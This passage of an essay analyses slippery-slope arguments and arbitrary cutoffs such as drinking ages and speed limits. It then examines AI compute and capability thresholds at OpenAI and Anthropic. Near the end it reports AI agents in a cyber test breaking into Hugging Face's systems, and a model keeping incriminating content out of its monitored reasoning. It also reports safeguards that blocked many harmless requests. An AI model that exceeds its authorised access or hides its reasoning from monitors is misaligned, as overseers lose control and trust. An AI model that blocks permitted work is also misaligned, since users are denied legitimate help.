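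That conclusion is reasonable for precedents, but the experiments don't show that people's values slide. The students knew nothing about Finnish policy except the government's earlier decisions, so each new decision was good evidence of where the government drew the line. People can also be wrong about similarity. Some opponents of gay marriage predicted that it would lead to marriage between species, which is convincing only to someone who already sees the two as alike. *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, 2025) summarises research by Haigh and colleagues, who found that attributes of the person making a slippery slope argument also affect how persuasive it is.

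### A test for both kinds of argument

These questions separate the sound arguments from the fallacious ones.

1. **Would the objection be just as strong against every possible line?** If so, it is also an objection to speed limits, and one can set it aside. "Nothing special happens at 10^26" fails this test. "Compute no longer tracks ability" passes, because it would not apply to a threshold based on ability.
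2. **Does the objection support having no line, or a different one?** If an operator's staff get round a four-hour limit by restarting the agent, she can count the total time across restarts.
3. **Who would take the next step, and why?** An argument against a first step should name the people and the mechanism. "There is no place to stop" does neither.
4. **How much more likely does the first step make the last one?** If there is a 60 per cent chance that an agent will get week-long runs after the operator allows four hours, and a 55 per cent chance even if she refuses, her refusal lowers the risk by only 5 percentage points. She should weigh those 5 points, multiplied by the harm, against the benefit of four-hour runs.
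5. **Could a firm limit further along make the first step safe?** If the operator can set one that her successors are likely to keep, she can allow the four hours. If they would probably extend it whenever someone asked, she has a good reason to refuse now, even if four hours would do no harm.

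## Why do arbitrary cutoffs such as legal ages and speed limits hold?

An operator risks less by allowing four-hour runs if she expects her successors to keep that limit. Many limits with no natural basis have lasted. For example, every American state has had a minimum drinking age of 21 since 1988, although people mature gradually.

People who defend an arbitrary cutoff can be right that there should be a precise line even if they can't justify its exact value. Suppose the total harm from a speed limit, counting both accidents and lost time, is lowest at 62 mph, and the harm above that minimum grows with the square of the distance from 62. A limit of 60 is 2 mph from the ideal and a limit of 82 is 20 mph from it, so a limit of 60 adds only a hundredth as much harm. Curves like this are nearly flat around their lowest point, so a rough estimate and a round number are usually good enough.

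### What a number adds

For a few years in the 1990s, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars. Drivers only had to keep to a speed that was reasonable in the conditions. A man ticketed for driving at 85 mph challenged this rule, and the state's Supreme Court struck it down as too vague in *State v. Stanko* (1998). Neither the officer nor the state's lawyers could say what the highest lawful speed would have been. Montana adopted a limit of 75 mph the following year. The choice of 75 rather than 74 is arbitrary, but drivers can know in advance whether they are breaking the limit.

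Vague rules also have advantages. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, points out that a ban on driving above 60 mph punishes someone who does 65 on an empty road in clear weather, and permits 59 on a crowded, icy one. A ban on driving at "an unsafe speed" avoids both mistakes, but gives police more room to apply it in arbitrary or biased ways. Jeremy Waldron argues in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* that using words like "reasonable" may show more respect for people's intelligence, because it requires them to think about what they are doing. But he acknowledges that a citizen and an official may reach different answers. With a numerical limit, the driver's speedometer and the officer's radar should roughly agree.

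Numbers also help people coordinate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called answers like these focal points. Noon works because each person expects the other to think of it, even if 12.20 would be just as convenient. He used the same idea to explain limits in war. Two enemies can both recognise "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would require them to agree on how much, where and against whom.

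The argument that one more step changes nothing can fail at a cutoff that everyone expects. Suppose an operator limits an AI agent's runs to 240 minutes. Before she announces the limit, a 241st minute only makes a run one minute longer. Once her staff all expect runs to end at 240, they also learn from a 241-minute run that the limit no longer binds, and they have no obvious place to expect the next stop. Her limit has made the principle "if n minutes are *permitted*, so are n + 1" false at 240, and her staff all know that it fails there.

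Someone who wanted to move the limit to 241 would have to explain why it shouldn't be 242 or 250, and the change would make people less sure that the next limit will last. Schelling's idea of focal points explains why it is easier to hold an existing or round number than to find a new stopping place just beyond it.

A precise limit also makes each decision quicker and easier. A shop assistant can check a birth date in a few seconds, but to judge whether a customer is mature enough to drink, she would have to interview him and probably argue with him. A precise limit makes breaches easier to notice too. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh describes slippery slopes where nobody changes their mind, but people pay little attention to each small shift. They are more likely to notice when someone crosses a published limit.

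### What happens at 21

The drinking age is useful for research because people two weeks short of 21 resemble people two weeks past it in health, income and temperament, but only the older group can buy alcohol legally. If deaths rise gradually with age but jump at 21, the law is the most likely reason for the jump. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. They fit one curve to the people below the cutoff and another to those above it, then measure the gap between the curves at the cutoff.

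*The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2007) applied this method to drinking and deaths. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Crime* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2015) applied it to nearly all arrests in California between 1979 and 2006, using each person's age in days.

| Outcome | Change at age 21 |
|---|---|
| Days on which people drink | +21% |
| All deaths | +9% |
| Deaths in motor accidents | +14% |
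| Alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths | +30% |
| Suicides | +15% |
| All arrests in California | +5.9% |
| Arrests for driving under the influence in California | +26% |

In California, the arrest rate was about 1,543 per 10,000 person-years just below age 21 and jumped by about 90 at 21 (a person-year is one person living for one year). Carpenter and Dobkin allowed separately for the birthday itself and the day after, so birthday parties don't explain the jump. In *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States*, Carpenter and Dobkin (2017) found that injuries rise too, with about 8 more hospital admissions and 71 more emergency visits per 10,000 person-years.

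The jump in arrests has other possible explanations. People who have just turned 21 may drink in bars, where the police are more likely to see them, but most of the additional arrests for assault followed incidents in people's homes. If young people had just postponed their drinking until 21, the increase should have faded quickly, but it lasted for at least a year. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use*, a study of fatally injured drivers, mentions that some people finish their education or start full-time work at around this age. These changes are unlikely to produce a sudden jump because they don't all happen on the same birthday.

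These results show that the cutoff changes behaviour, not that 21 is the right place for it. If the legal age were 18 or 23, there would probably be a jump at that age. In Finland, people may drive a car and buy beer and wine at 18, but may buy spirits only at 20. *Coming of Age* (2025) found that deaths and hospital stays there jump at 18, partly because of cars, with further harm from alcohol at 20. Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman found in *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control* that Canada's drinking age, which is 18 or 19 depending on the province, reduces deaths among young men but has much less effect on women. They link this difference to extreme drinking, which the limit reduces only among men.

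Choosing a cutoff requires knowing what happens when it moves. Conversable Economist's *The case against reducing the drinking age* (2011) summarises a review by Carpenter and Dobkin, which also used the many changes that American states made in the 1970s and 1980s. A drinking age of 18 would cause about 8 more deaths per 100,000 person-years among those it affected, or nearly a thousand a year among the roughly 12 million Americans in that age group. The blogger had been inclined to favour 18, reasoning that people old enough to fight in Afghanistan are old enough to drink, but thought the evidence leaned against it.

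Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum dispute that the higher drinking age saved so many lives. In *Does the minimum legal drinking age save lives* (2009), they argue that the reduction in road deaths came mostly from states that raised their drinking age before the federal government pressed them to, and that even there it didn't last much beyond the first year. *Preventing Impaired Driving*, an earlier review, counted 29 studies of states that raised the age, 20 of which found significantly fewer crashes and crash deaths among people under 21. States that chose a higher age early may also have been doing other things about drunk driving, so I trust the jump in deaths at the 21st birthday more than the comparisons between states. DeSimone checked the birthday results with newer data in *Alcohol-Induced Deaths & the Minimum Legal Drinking Age*. Deaths whose records mention alcohol still jumped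 at 21, but the jump in suicides had shrunk considerably.

Many teenagers also ignore the legal drinking age. According to *Preventing Impaired Driving*, 88 per cent of American high-school seniors in 1980 had drunk alcohol in the previous year. In 1997, when the drinking age was 21 in every state, 75 per cent had. Over the same period, the share who had recently had five or more drinks on one occasion fell from 41 to 31 per cent. A cutoff can therefore be useful even if most of the people it covers break it at some point.

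### Speed limits and cameras

In 1987, the American government let states raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimated that the higher limit raised average speeds by about 2.5 mph, or 4 per cent, and death rates by roughly 35 per cent. That is about twice the increase predicted by a common rule of thumb, that deaths rise with the fourth power of average speed (1.04⁴ ≈ 1.17, or 17 per cent). Both figures suggest that the limit mattered, even though average speeds rose by only a quarter of the extra 10 mph.

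Ashenfelter and Greenstone also calculated that the higher limit saved about 125,000 hours of travel, or a little over 14 years, for each additional death. A legislature has to decide whether the time saved justifies the deaths, and reasonable people could choose a limit of 60, 65 or 70 mph.

Studies of speed cameras test the effect of enforcement when the limit stays the same. *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson et al., 2010) reviewed 35 of them. Average speeds fell by 1 to 15 per cent, and the share of drivers who were speeding fell by 14 to 65 per cent. Near the cameras, crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11 to 44 per cent. Some of the fall in crashes might have happened anyway, since authorities tend to install cameras after an unusually bad run of crashes, but the fall in speeding is harder to explain by chance.

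### Does a tolerated speed keep rising?

Police often enforce a higher limit than the one on the sign. A commenter on the essay *Brackets are a bad way to regulate* claims that driving 9 over the limit is legal in practice. Published British police guidance suggests that officers normally start issuing penalties at 10 per cent plus 2 mph above the limit, which is 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and 79 mph on a 70 mph motorway. The margin allows for errors in the equipment, but drivers can also use it to go faster than the posted limit.

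British police have not moved from tolerating 79 mph on motorways to tolerating 89, then 99, even though drivers may treat 79 as the real limit. The government's traffic counts found that more than half of cars on motorways exceeded 70 mph in the early 2000s, and slightly less than half have done so in recent years. The margin seems to have become a second limit, and it is stable because the police calculate it from the posted limit, which is fixed. If officers instead stopped only cars that were clearly faster than the rest, nothing would prevent all the traffic from speeding up.

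A stable speed may not be a good one. *Libertarian paternalism* (2017) explains that people can settle on a pattern that nobody has a reason to leave as long as everyone else keeps to it, even if another pattern would be better for everyone. Which pattern they reach may depend arbitrarily on where they started. A driver may feel unsafe at 65 when the cars around her are doing 75, but she might have been just as content at 65 if everyone else had been driving 65 too.

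Drift is more likely when officials move the limit itself to match what people do. American engineers have often set limits near the speed that 85 per cent of drivers stay under. Suppose that speed is 65 mph on a road with a limit of 55, and that raising the limit by 1 mph makes it rise by r mph. If engineers keep resetting the limit to whatever the latest survey shows, the limit approaches

55 + 10/(1 − r).

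The limit levels off only if each increase in it produces a smaller increase in drivers' speed. If speed rises by a quarter of each increase (r = 0.25), roughly the response in 1987, the limit will go to 65 mph, then 67.5, then 68.1, and will never pass 68.4. But if drivers always go 10 mph above the limit, r is 1, and every survey will justify raising it by another 10 mph.

Staff who routinely let an agent run ten minutes past its 240-minute limit will stop it at 250 minutes, and this may continue for years. But if the operator then raises the official limit to 250 to match practice, and staff allow ten minutes beyond that as well, she has started a series of increases with no stopping point.

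Legislatures sometimes move a cutoff. Britain lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, the United States did the same in 1971, and Austria went from 18 to 16 in 2007. These were large changes between whole numbers, years apart, and each needed a law or a constitutional amendment. One cutoff can also influence another. Americans argued that a man old enough to be drafted at 18 was old enough to vote, and when the voting age came down, many states lowered their drinking ages too. But lowering a cutoff doesn't always lead to lowering it further, since most of those states had to raise the drinking age again in the 1980s.

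### Gathering below the line

People who want to avoid the consequences of a cutoff often stop just short of it. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that unusually many French firms had just under 50 employees, the size at which many additional labour rules begin. A firm that would like to hire a fiftieth person may decide that doing so isn't worth the extra paperwork.

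The essay *Brackets are a bad way to regulate* argues that stepped rules almost always push people towards the top of their step. A hotel that charges for a whole extra night when a guest leaves a minute late gives her no reason to hurry once that minute has passed. The essay's historical example is eighteenth-century England, where punishment jumped from nothing to death. Stealing goods worth more than 12 pence could be a capital crime, and juries sometimes pretended that the goods had been worth less than the cutoff because the penalty above it seemed monstrous.

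Gathering just below a cutoff is also a sign that the cutoff is working, since nobody would bother to stay below a line that had no effect. A speed limit of 70 has worked if thousands of drivers slow to 69 because of it. Gathering is more worrying when the measured quantity is only a proxy for what the rules are meant to control. An owner who splits a company of 90 people into two companies of 45 has avoided the rules without changing anything they were meant to control. An AI developer that stays just below a compute threshold may or may not have built a less dangerous model.

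### The costs of precision

Timothy Endicott, who gave the example of the delayed trials, thinks precise laws, like vague ones, can be arbitrary. Asgeirsson explains that Endicott therefore wants to revise the usual ideal of the rule of law, under which a legal system improves as it removes vagueness. The example seems to require that one more day of delay never matters, but Asgeirsson notes that Endicott could make nearly the same point using only borderline cases.

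Kolber's complaint instead concerns the consequences of being over the line. A law is *smooth* if gradual changes in conduct produce gradual changes in the legal result, like a dimmer switch. It is *bumpy* if a small change in conduct sometimes makes no difference and sometimes an enormous one, like an ordinary light switch. A flat $100 fine for speeding is bumpy. A fine of $10 for every mile per hour over the limit is much smoother, since a driver would pay $10 for going 1 mph over and $300 for going 30 mph over.

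He gives a harsher example from Arkansas, where selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence. A seller 1,001 feet away gets no addition, and one 100 feet away gets the same as one at 900. Suppose that sellers at around 1,000 feet deserve an extra five years. Because the law can add only zero or ten, each of them gets five years too few or too many, wherever the line is. Few people may be affected, so the total error can be small, but those close to the line bear all of it.

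A line is also hard to place without knowing its purpose. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, asks the reader to imagine a hundred women standing in order of height and to say where the "tall" ones begin. The task makes little sense until the reader knows whether "tall" means tall enough to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball. American jurors face a similar problem when they must decide whether a driver who killed someone was reckless enough for murder or only for manslaughter, because courts usually don't tell them what sentence each verdict carries. The same word can also mark different lines in different places. If murder sentences start at 11 years in one state and 15 in another, a killing that deserves 12 years is murder in the first state and manslaughter in the second.

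Kolber accepts that some sudden jumps in the law are worth having, because they make cases easier to decide, limit officials' discretion and give people fair notice. He also concedes that people might never notice small increases in punishment, in which case only a jump would deter them. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, agrees that smooth laws would be better in principle but doubts that they are easy to write, because lawyers disagree about what to measure. A speeding fine could depend on speed alone, or on traffic, weather and visibility too. *Marry me a little* argues that laws that use numbers can be both precise and fair, but that the law also needs concepts for which this isn't possible, such as marriage, which doesn't come in degrees.

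These replies are strongest where the decision is yes or no. A 17-year-old could in theory have nine-tenths of a vote, but few people would want to run an election with fractional votes. For other decisions, lawmakers can often keep a sharp line but make the change at it smaller. The $10 fine still begins at an exact speed, so drivers still have a focal point. Finland's two drinking ages make the change somewhat more gradual, since young people can buy beer before they can buy vodka. The operator could similarly remove the agent's riskiest permissions after two hours and stop it after four.

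### What keeps a cutoff in place

Cutoffs last longer when anyone can check them. Age is almost ideal because a birth certificate records it and people can't change it to avoid a rule. Speed is nearly as good because instruments can measure it. No instrument can measure "substantial pain", which can make an act assault in New York, so a jury could move that line without anyone being able to prove it.

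A cutoff is also safer when its enforcer neither picks the cases nor gains from the result. A speed camera photographs every car above its setting, whatever the driver's reason for speeding. An undercover officer who arranges to buy drugs can expose the seller to the extra ten years by choosing to meet 900 feet from a school instead of 1,100. A shop that profits from every sale is tempted to sell to customers under the legal age. For the same reason, the operator shouldn't leave the four-hour limit to the team whose project is running late.

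A salient number is easier to defend than a carefully calculated one. If a committee calculated that the best drinking age was 20 years and 7 months, it would have to defend its calculations whenever new data arrived. It wouldn't have to do this for 21, which doesn't depend on a precise calculation. But there may be several salient numbers, and people can always argue for 18 instead of 21.

Finally, a cutoff holds better if it is expensive to change. A 1984 federal law let states choose their own drinking age but withheld part of their highway money if they chose one below 21. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1987. A state that wanted to try 20 would lose money, even though the difference between 20 and 21 is small. Such penalties protect bad limits as well as good ones, so changing a limit should be slow but possible.

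A limit may have lasted only because it never constrained anyone. In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. For decades nobody could keep an embryo alive that long, though many people cited the limit as a successful line on a gradual scale. Researchers came within a day or so of it in 2016, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket ban on going further. The society only had to revise its guidelines, but scientists in Britain would need a new Act of Parliament to go past 14 days.

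## How do the AI thresholds in force handle gradual change?

The 14-day limit went untested for decades, but AI developers reached some of their own thresholds within three years of writing them. Some AI thresholds are numbers in laws, and others are descriptions of dangerous abilities, which the developers write and apply themselves. It is easy to tell which models a numerical threshold covers, but the number may have little to do with how dangerous they are. Descriptions relate more directly to the danger, but somebody has to judge whether a model fits them.

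### The numbers in law

The AI thresholds in the European Union, California and New York are all based on the number of operations used to train a model. California and New York also consider the developer's revenue.

| Law | Cutoff | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Applies to new models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
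| California (SB 53) | 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| California, large developers | The same, plus revenue over $500 million | Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 10^26 operations, plus revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

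Illinois also has an AI law with a fixed threshold, which Maldonado criticises along with the others.

The European threshold of 10^25 creates only a presumption that a model poses large-scale risk. A developer whose model passes it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and how many businesses use it. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer must argue for an exemption or the Commission must argue for imposing the duties.

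California counts later fine-tuning together with the original training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then fine-tunes it three times with 1.5 × 10^25 each. No single stage reaches 10^26, but the total is 1.15 × 10^26, so the law applies. This works like a risk budget, whereas the EU's one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model applies to each modification separately.

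The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue jumps from $400 million to $5 billion keeps its lighter duties until January. A bigger problem is that a developer's revenue doesn't measure what its model can do. If two companies train equally dangerous models and only one earns more than $500 million, only that one has to publish a plan for preventing a catastrophe.

Lawmakers expected the thresholds to become outdated. The European Commission may change the EU threshold as hardware and training methods improve, and California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting in 2027, on whether to update the state law's definitions. But neither threshold adjusts automatically, so both become less accurate until someone changes them.

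### What a count of training operations leaves out

Koessler and colleagues call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk", but would still use it as a first filter. A developer can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins, when nobody can test the model's abilities. If the first duties are light, catching some harmless models does less damage than missing a dangerous one.

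That can happen because a model can often do more if it uses more computation while it works. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes an experiment in which Astra had to break into a widely used web browser and could run up to 64 subagents, or helper agents, at once. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version. If OpenAI had stopped a single agent after an hour, the training compute would have been the same, but the test would probably have found much less. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test involving software vulnerabilities.

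A law can't simply add this computation to the total, because customers decide how much to buy after the model is on sale. It could require developers to test each model with at least as much computation as a determined customer could afford. But that would be a test of the model's ability, and counting training operations is attractive because it doesn't require such a test.

The count of computation also doesn't reflect which tasks a model was trained on. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), notes that Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. He writes that its general ability seems only modestly below that of Claude Fable 5, but that it can't combine many attacks the way Mythos 5 can. He attributes this partly to the missing training. A developer could use the same amount of computation to train a model that is better at hacking.

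### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

A company that crosses a sharp cutoff may only have to write a vague one of its own. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but lets them choose those thresholds. Sixteen companies had made a similar promise at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Koessler and colleagues report that the companies promised to say at what point severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced.

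Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs safeguards before it goes on sale, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders oversees this and recommends safeguards, and the company's top management makes the final decision.

Neither level has a precise boundary, so OpenAI often has to decide without proof. It could wait until it is sure that a model has crossed, or add the safeguards as soon as crossing seems possible. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost C, missing safeguards would cost L, and the chance that the model has crossed is p. Adding the safeguards is the better choice if

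p × L > (1 − p) × C, that is, if p > C/(C + L).

If missing a danger would be 99 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, a 1 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify the precaution. This is a good argument for acting when in doubt, but somebody still has to estimate how likely the danger is and how bad each mistake would be.

### High as a precaution

OpenAI first used a precautionary High rating in biology for its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and later gave Astra the same rating. OpenAI has not established that Astra gives beginners the help this level describes, and says further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. It relied on red-teaming, outside tests and four sets of questions about laboratory work, whose cutoffs were based on how well human experts did.

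| Test | Cutoff | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as successes, since a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. This puts Astra over the cutoff on the third test, where its raw score of 63.3 per cent is well below it. The adjustment is generous, but the more cautious one of leaving refusals out gives the same result. If Astra refused about 27 per cent of the questions, it answered about 86 per cent of the rest correctly.

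So OpenAI treated doubt as danger at the High level, but it was less strict about Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without a human. Astra reached none of the cutoffs on four tests, three of them new, even in a version trained not to refuse. The closest result was 0.53 against a cutoff of 0.60, on a test with viruses used in gene therapy. But OpenAI calls all four cutoffs preliminary and says that three were difficult to set. If it had treated doubts about the cutoffs as it treated refusals, it might have decided that 0.53 was too close to the cutoff to rule out Critical capability. The other three results were much further below their cutoffs, which makes it easier to accept OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below Critical.

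### Astra and the Critical cyber level

OpenAI handled the same level differently in cybersecurity. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this view the night before, after a few days of tests. Without waiting for a firmer answer, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor everything the model did as an agent.

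The second reason for caution was that in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI later said it had stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after saying it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, OpenAI concluded that it did. It released Astra two days later.

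A model can reach this level by exploiting unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when told only the goal. The strongest evidence came from tests in which Astra broke into a browser and the core of an operating system while OpenAI's experts watched but were not allowed to give it ideas. OpenAI gives less weight to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training.

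Outside evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid the label and could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, but it chose the stricter reading.

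OpenAI could still release Astra despite the label. Its framework allows it to sell a Critical model once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and OpenAI judges that too. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5 per cent got past the model but would still have faced other safeguards. Some of those safeguards monitor the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI admits that Astra is better than Sol at keeping incriminating information out of it. People who agree that Astra is Critical could still disagree about whether its safeguards were sufficient.

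Safeguards also interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that safeguards may pause or stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Taking precautions when in doubt burdens everyone less if a company can later remove any that prove unnecessary.

### Above one weapons threshold, below the next

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that a model now reaches CB-2 only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

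Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, places the model above CB-1 but not at CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

The judgment about Opus 5.5 therefore depends on earlier ones, which were not easy. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card that Anthropic published in June, calls the finding that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 stressed that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Mowshowitz accepts that a model roughly as capable as one below the threshold should be below it too, provided that its lower price and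 higher speed don't change the answer. They could change it if an attacker needs many attempts.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the evidence about the model that Opus 5.5 was compared with. The review points out that Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The reviewers know of no new automated test for CB-2 since May. Tests that need many people are hard to repeat for each release, so a company that releases a model every few weeks has a reason to rely on comparisons.

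Doubt about Opus 5.5 affected Anthropic's safeguards more than its verdict. The company concluded that the model was below CB-2 but still gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 explains that the company could not rule out that the earlier model had reached the next level of risk, known as ASL-3, and so released it under the ASL-3 safeguards, as the written rule required. Both models were more heavily protected as a result, but in 2026 Anthropic went further than its finding required. It could more easily drop the extra protection for Opus 5.5 later, because no threshold requires it.

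Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic has cut the number of biology requests it blocks by about 85 per cent, because too many of the blocked requests had been harmless. It still blocks work with dangerous uses, such as virology. Whether the change reduced the margin of safety depends on how many of the requests it no longer blocks are dangerous, which outsiders can't check.

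### When is an AI researcher too autonomous?

Whether a model is too autonomous is harder to test than what it knows about biology, because a model can take over research gradually. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. No percentage marks the point where the model is doing too much, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the rating standard could also drift.

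Anthropic's threshold is instead defined by a result, a sustained doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI. Anthropic found no such doubling with Opus 5.5 and judged the model far from able to replace its researchers.

The two figures are compatible. Suppose Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly, and people did the rest at their old speed. The research would then take 74 per cent as long as before, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, people would also have to do their 74 per cent about 1.5 times as fast. This is a simplification, since Claude may do work that nobody would otherwise have done, but it shows why Claude's share can rise rapidly without progress doubling.

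It is also hard to tell when the doubling has happened. One estimate found that Anthropic's models had lately been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but it was too uncertain to show whether the pace had doubled. Even an exact figure wouldn't show how much of the speed-up came from AI rather than from more staff or chips. The word "sustained" is also vague, because nobody has said how many months are enough.

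For this reason the evidence tends to depend on judgment. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticises the February decision on Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model made a program run 427 times as fast, well past the 300-fold mark that represented about 40 hours of expert work. According to the paper, tests like this could no longer rule out dangerous autonomy, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees and on general impressions. People who work with a model every day know a lot about it, but 16 is a small sample, and all of them work for the company that wants to release it.

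Anthropic also asked METR to evaluate Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had ten working days and used five tasks, including speeding up the training of a small language model. Its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. But METR emphasises that it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

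### A pause with a condition

A threshold's effect depends on what a company must do after crossing it. In earlier editions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards in time. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

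The argument for this change is that if one company pauses, less careful ones may just overtake it. That would be a strong argument if the others were about to build the same thing with weaker safeguards. But the condition makes the decision depend on two vague judgments, how great the danger is and whether the company is clearly ahead. Companies at the frontier are usually close together. If three are level and each will stop only when it is clearly ahead, none will stop, even if all three think the risk is too high.

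The same edition relies less on yes-or-no thresholds in general. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company now puts more weight on regular reports about overall risk. It adds that Anthropic must discuss how a "significantly more capable" new model affects the latest of those reports. An overall assessment suits a gradual danger because it can take account of many small changes at once, but outsiders have more difficulty telling when it should have led to a different decision.

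OpenAI's pause in August shows that a company can stop some of its work without being sure that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI chose the length of that pause and the conditions for ending it. An advance promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping is expensive and the people in charge would rather continue.

### Starting from the risk

Koessler and colleagues would start with how much risk people are willing to accept. A risk threshold might be that AI must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. They recommend using risk thresholds to work out which abilities are too dangerous, and then relying mainly on the resulting ability thresholds for everyday decisions.

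For example, suppose society accepts at most a 0.1 per cent chance per year that an AI model enables a disastrous attack. If N groups would try, the model without safeguards would add u to each group's chance of success, and safeguards stop a share b of the attempts, then the expected number of such attacks is

N × u × (1 − b).

If there are 200 groups and safeguards stop 90 per cent of attempts, u must be no more than 0.005 per cent. A model that helped more than this would need better safeguards. If the safeguards stopped 99 per cent of attempts, u could be ten times as large.

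The rule has the advantage of covering both abilities and safeguards, and a company that sets the limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever its model does is acceptable. The rule would also direct money to where it reduces risk the most. However, u would also be ten times as large if there were only 20 groups, and nobody knows how many there are, so a company that wants to release a model can choose the lower number. Koessler and colleagues see this incentive to produce low estimates as a serious objection, along with the difficulty of weighing AI's benefits against its harms. They think regulators have the best claim to set the limit.

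Rating risk in words doesn't avoid the problem. Anthropic rated the risk of Fable 5 acting against its developers' intentions as "very low", according to its July card, but by September it rated the corresponding overall risk as "low". In between, it reported "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A rule to proceed only if the risk is low would have allowed Anthropic to proceed under either rating, and nobody could say how much the risk would have to grow before the next word applied.

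### Warnings and safety margins

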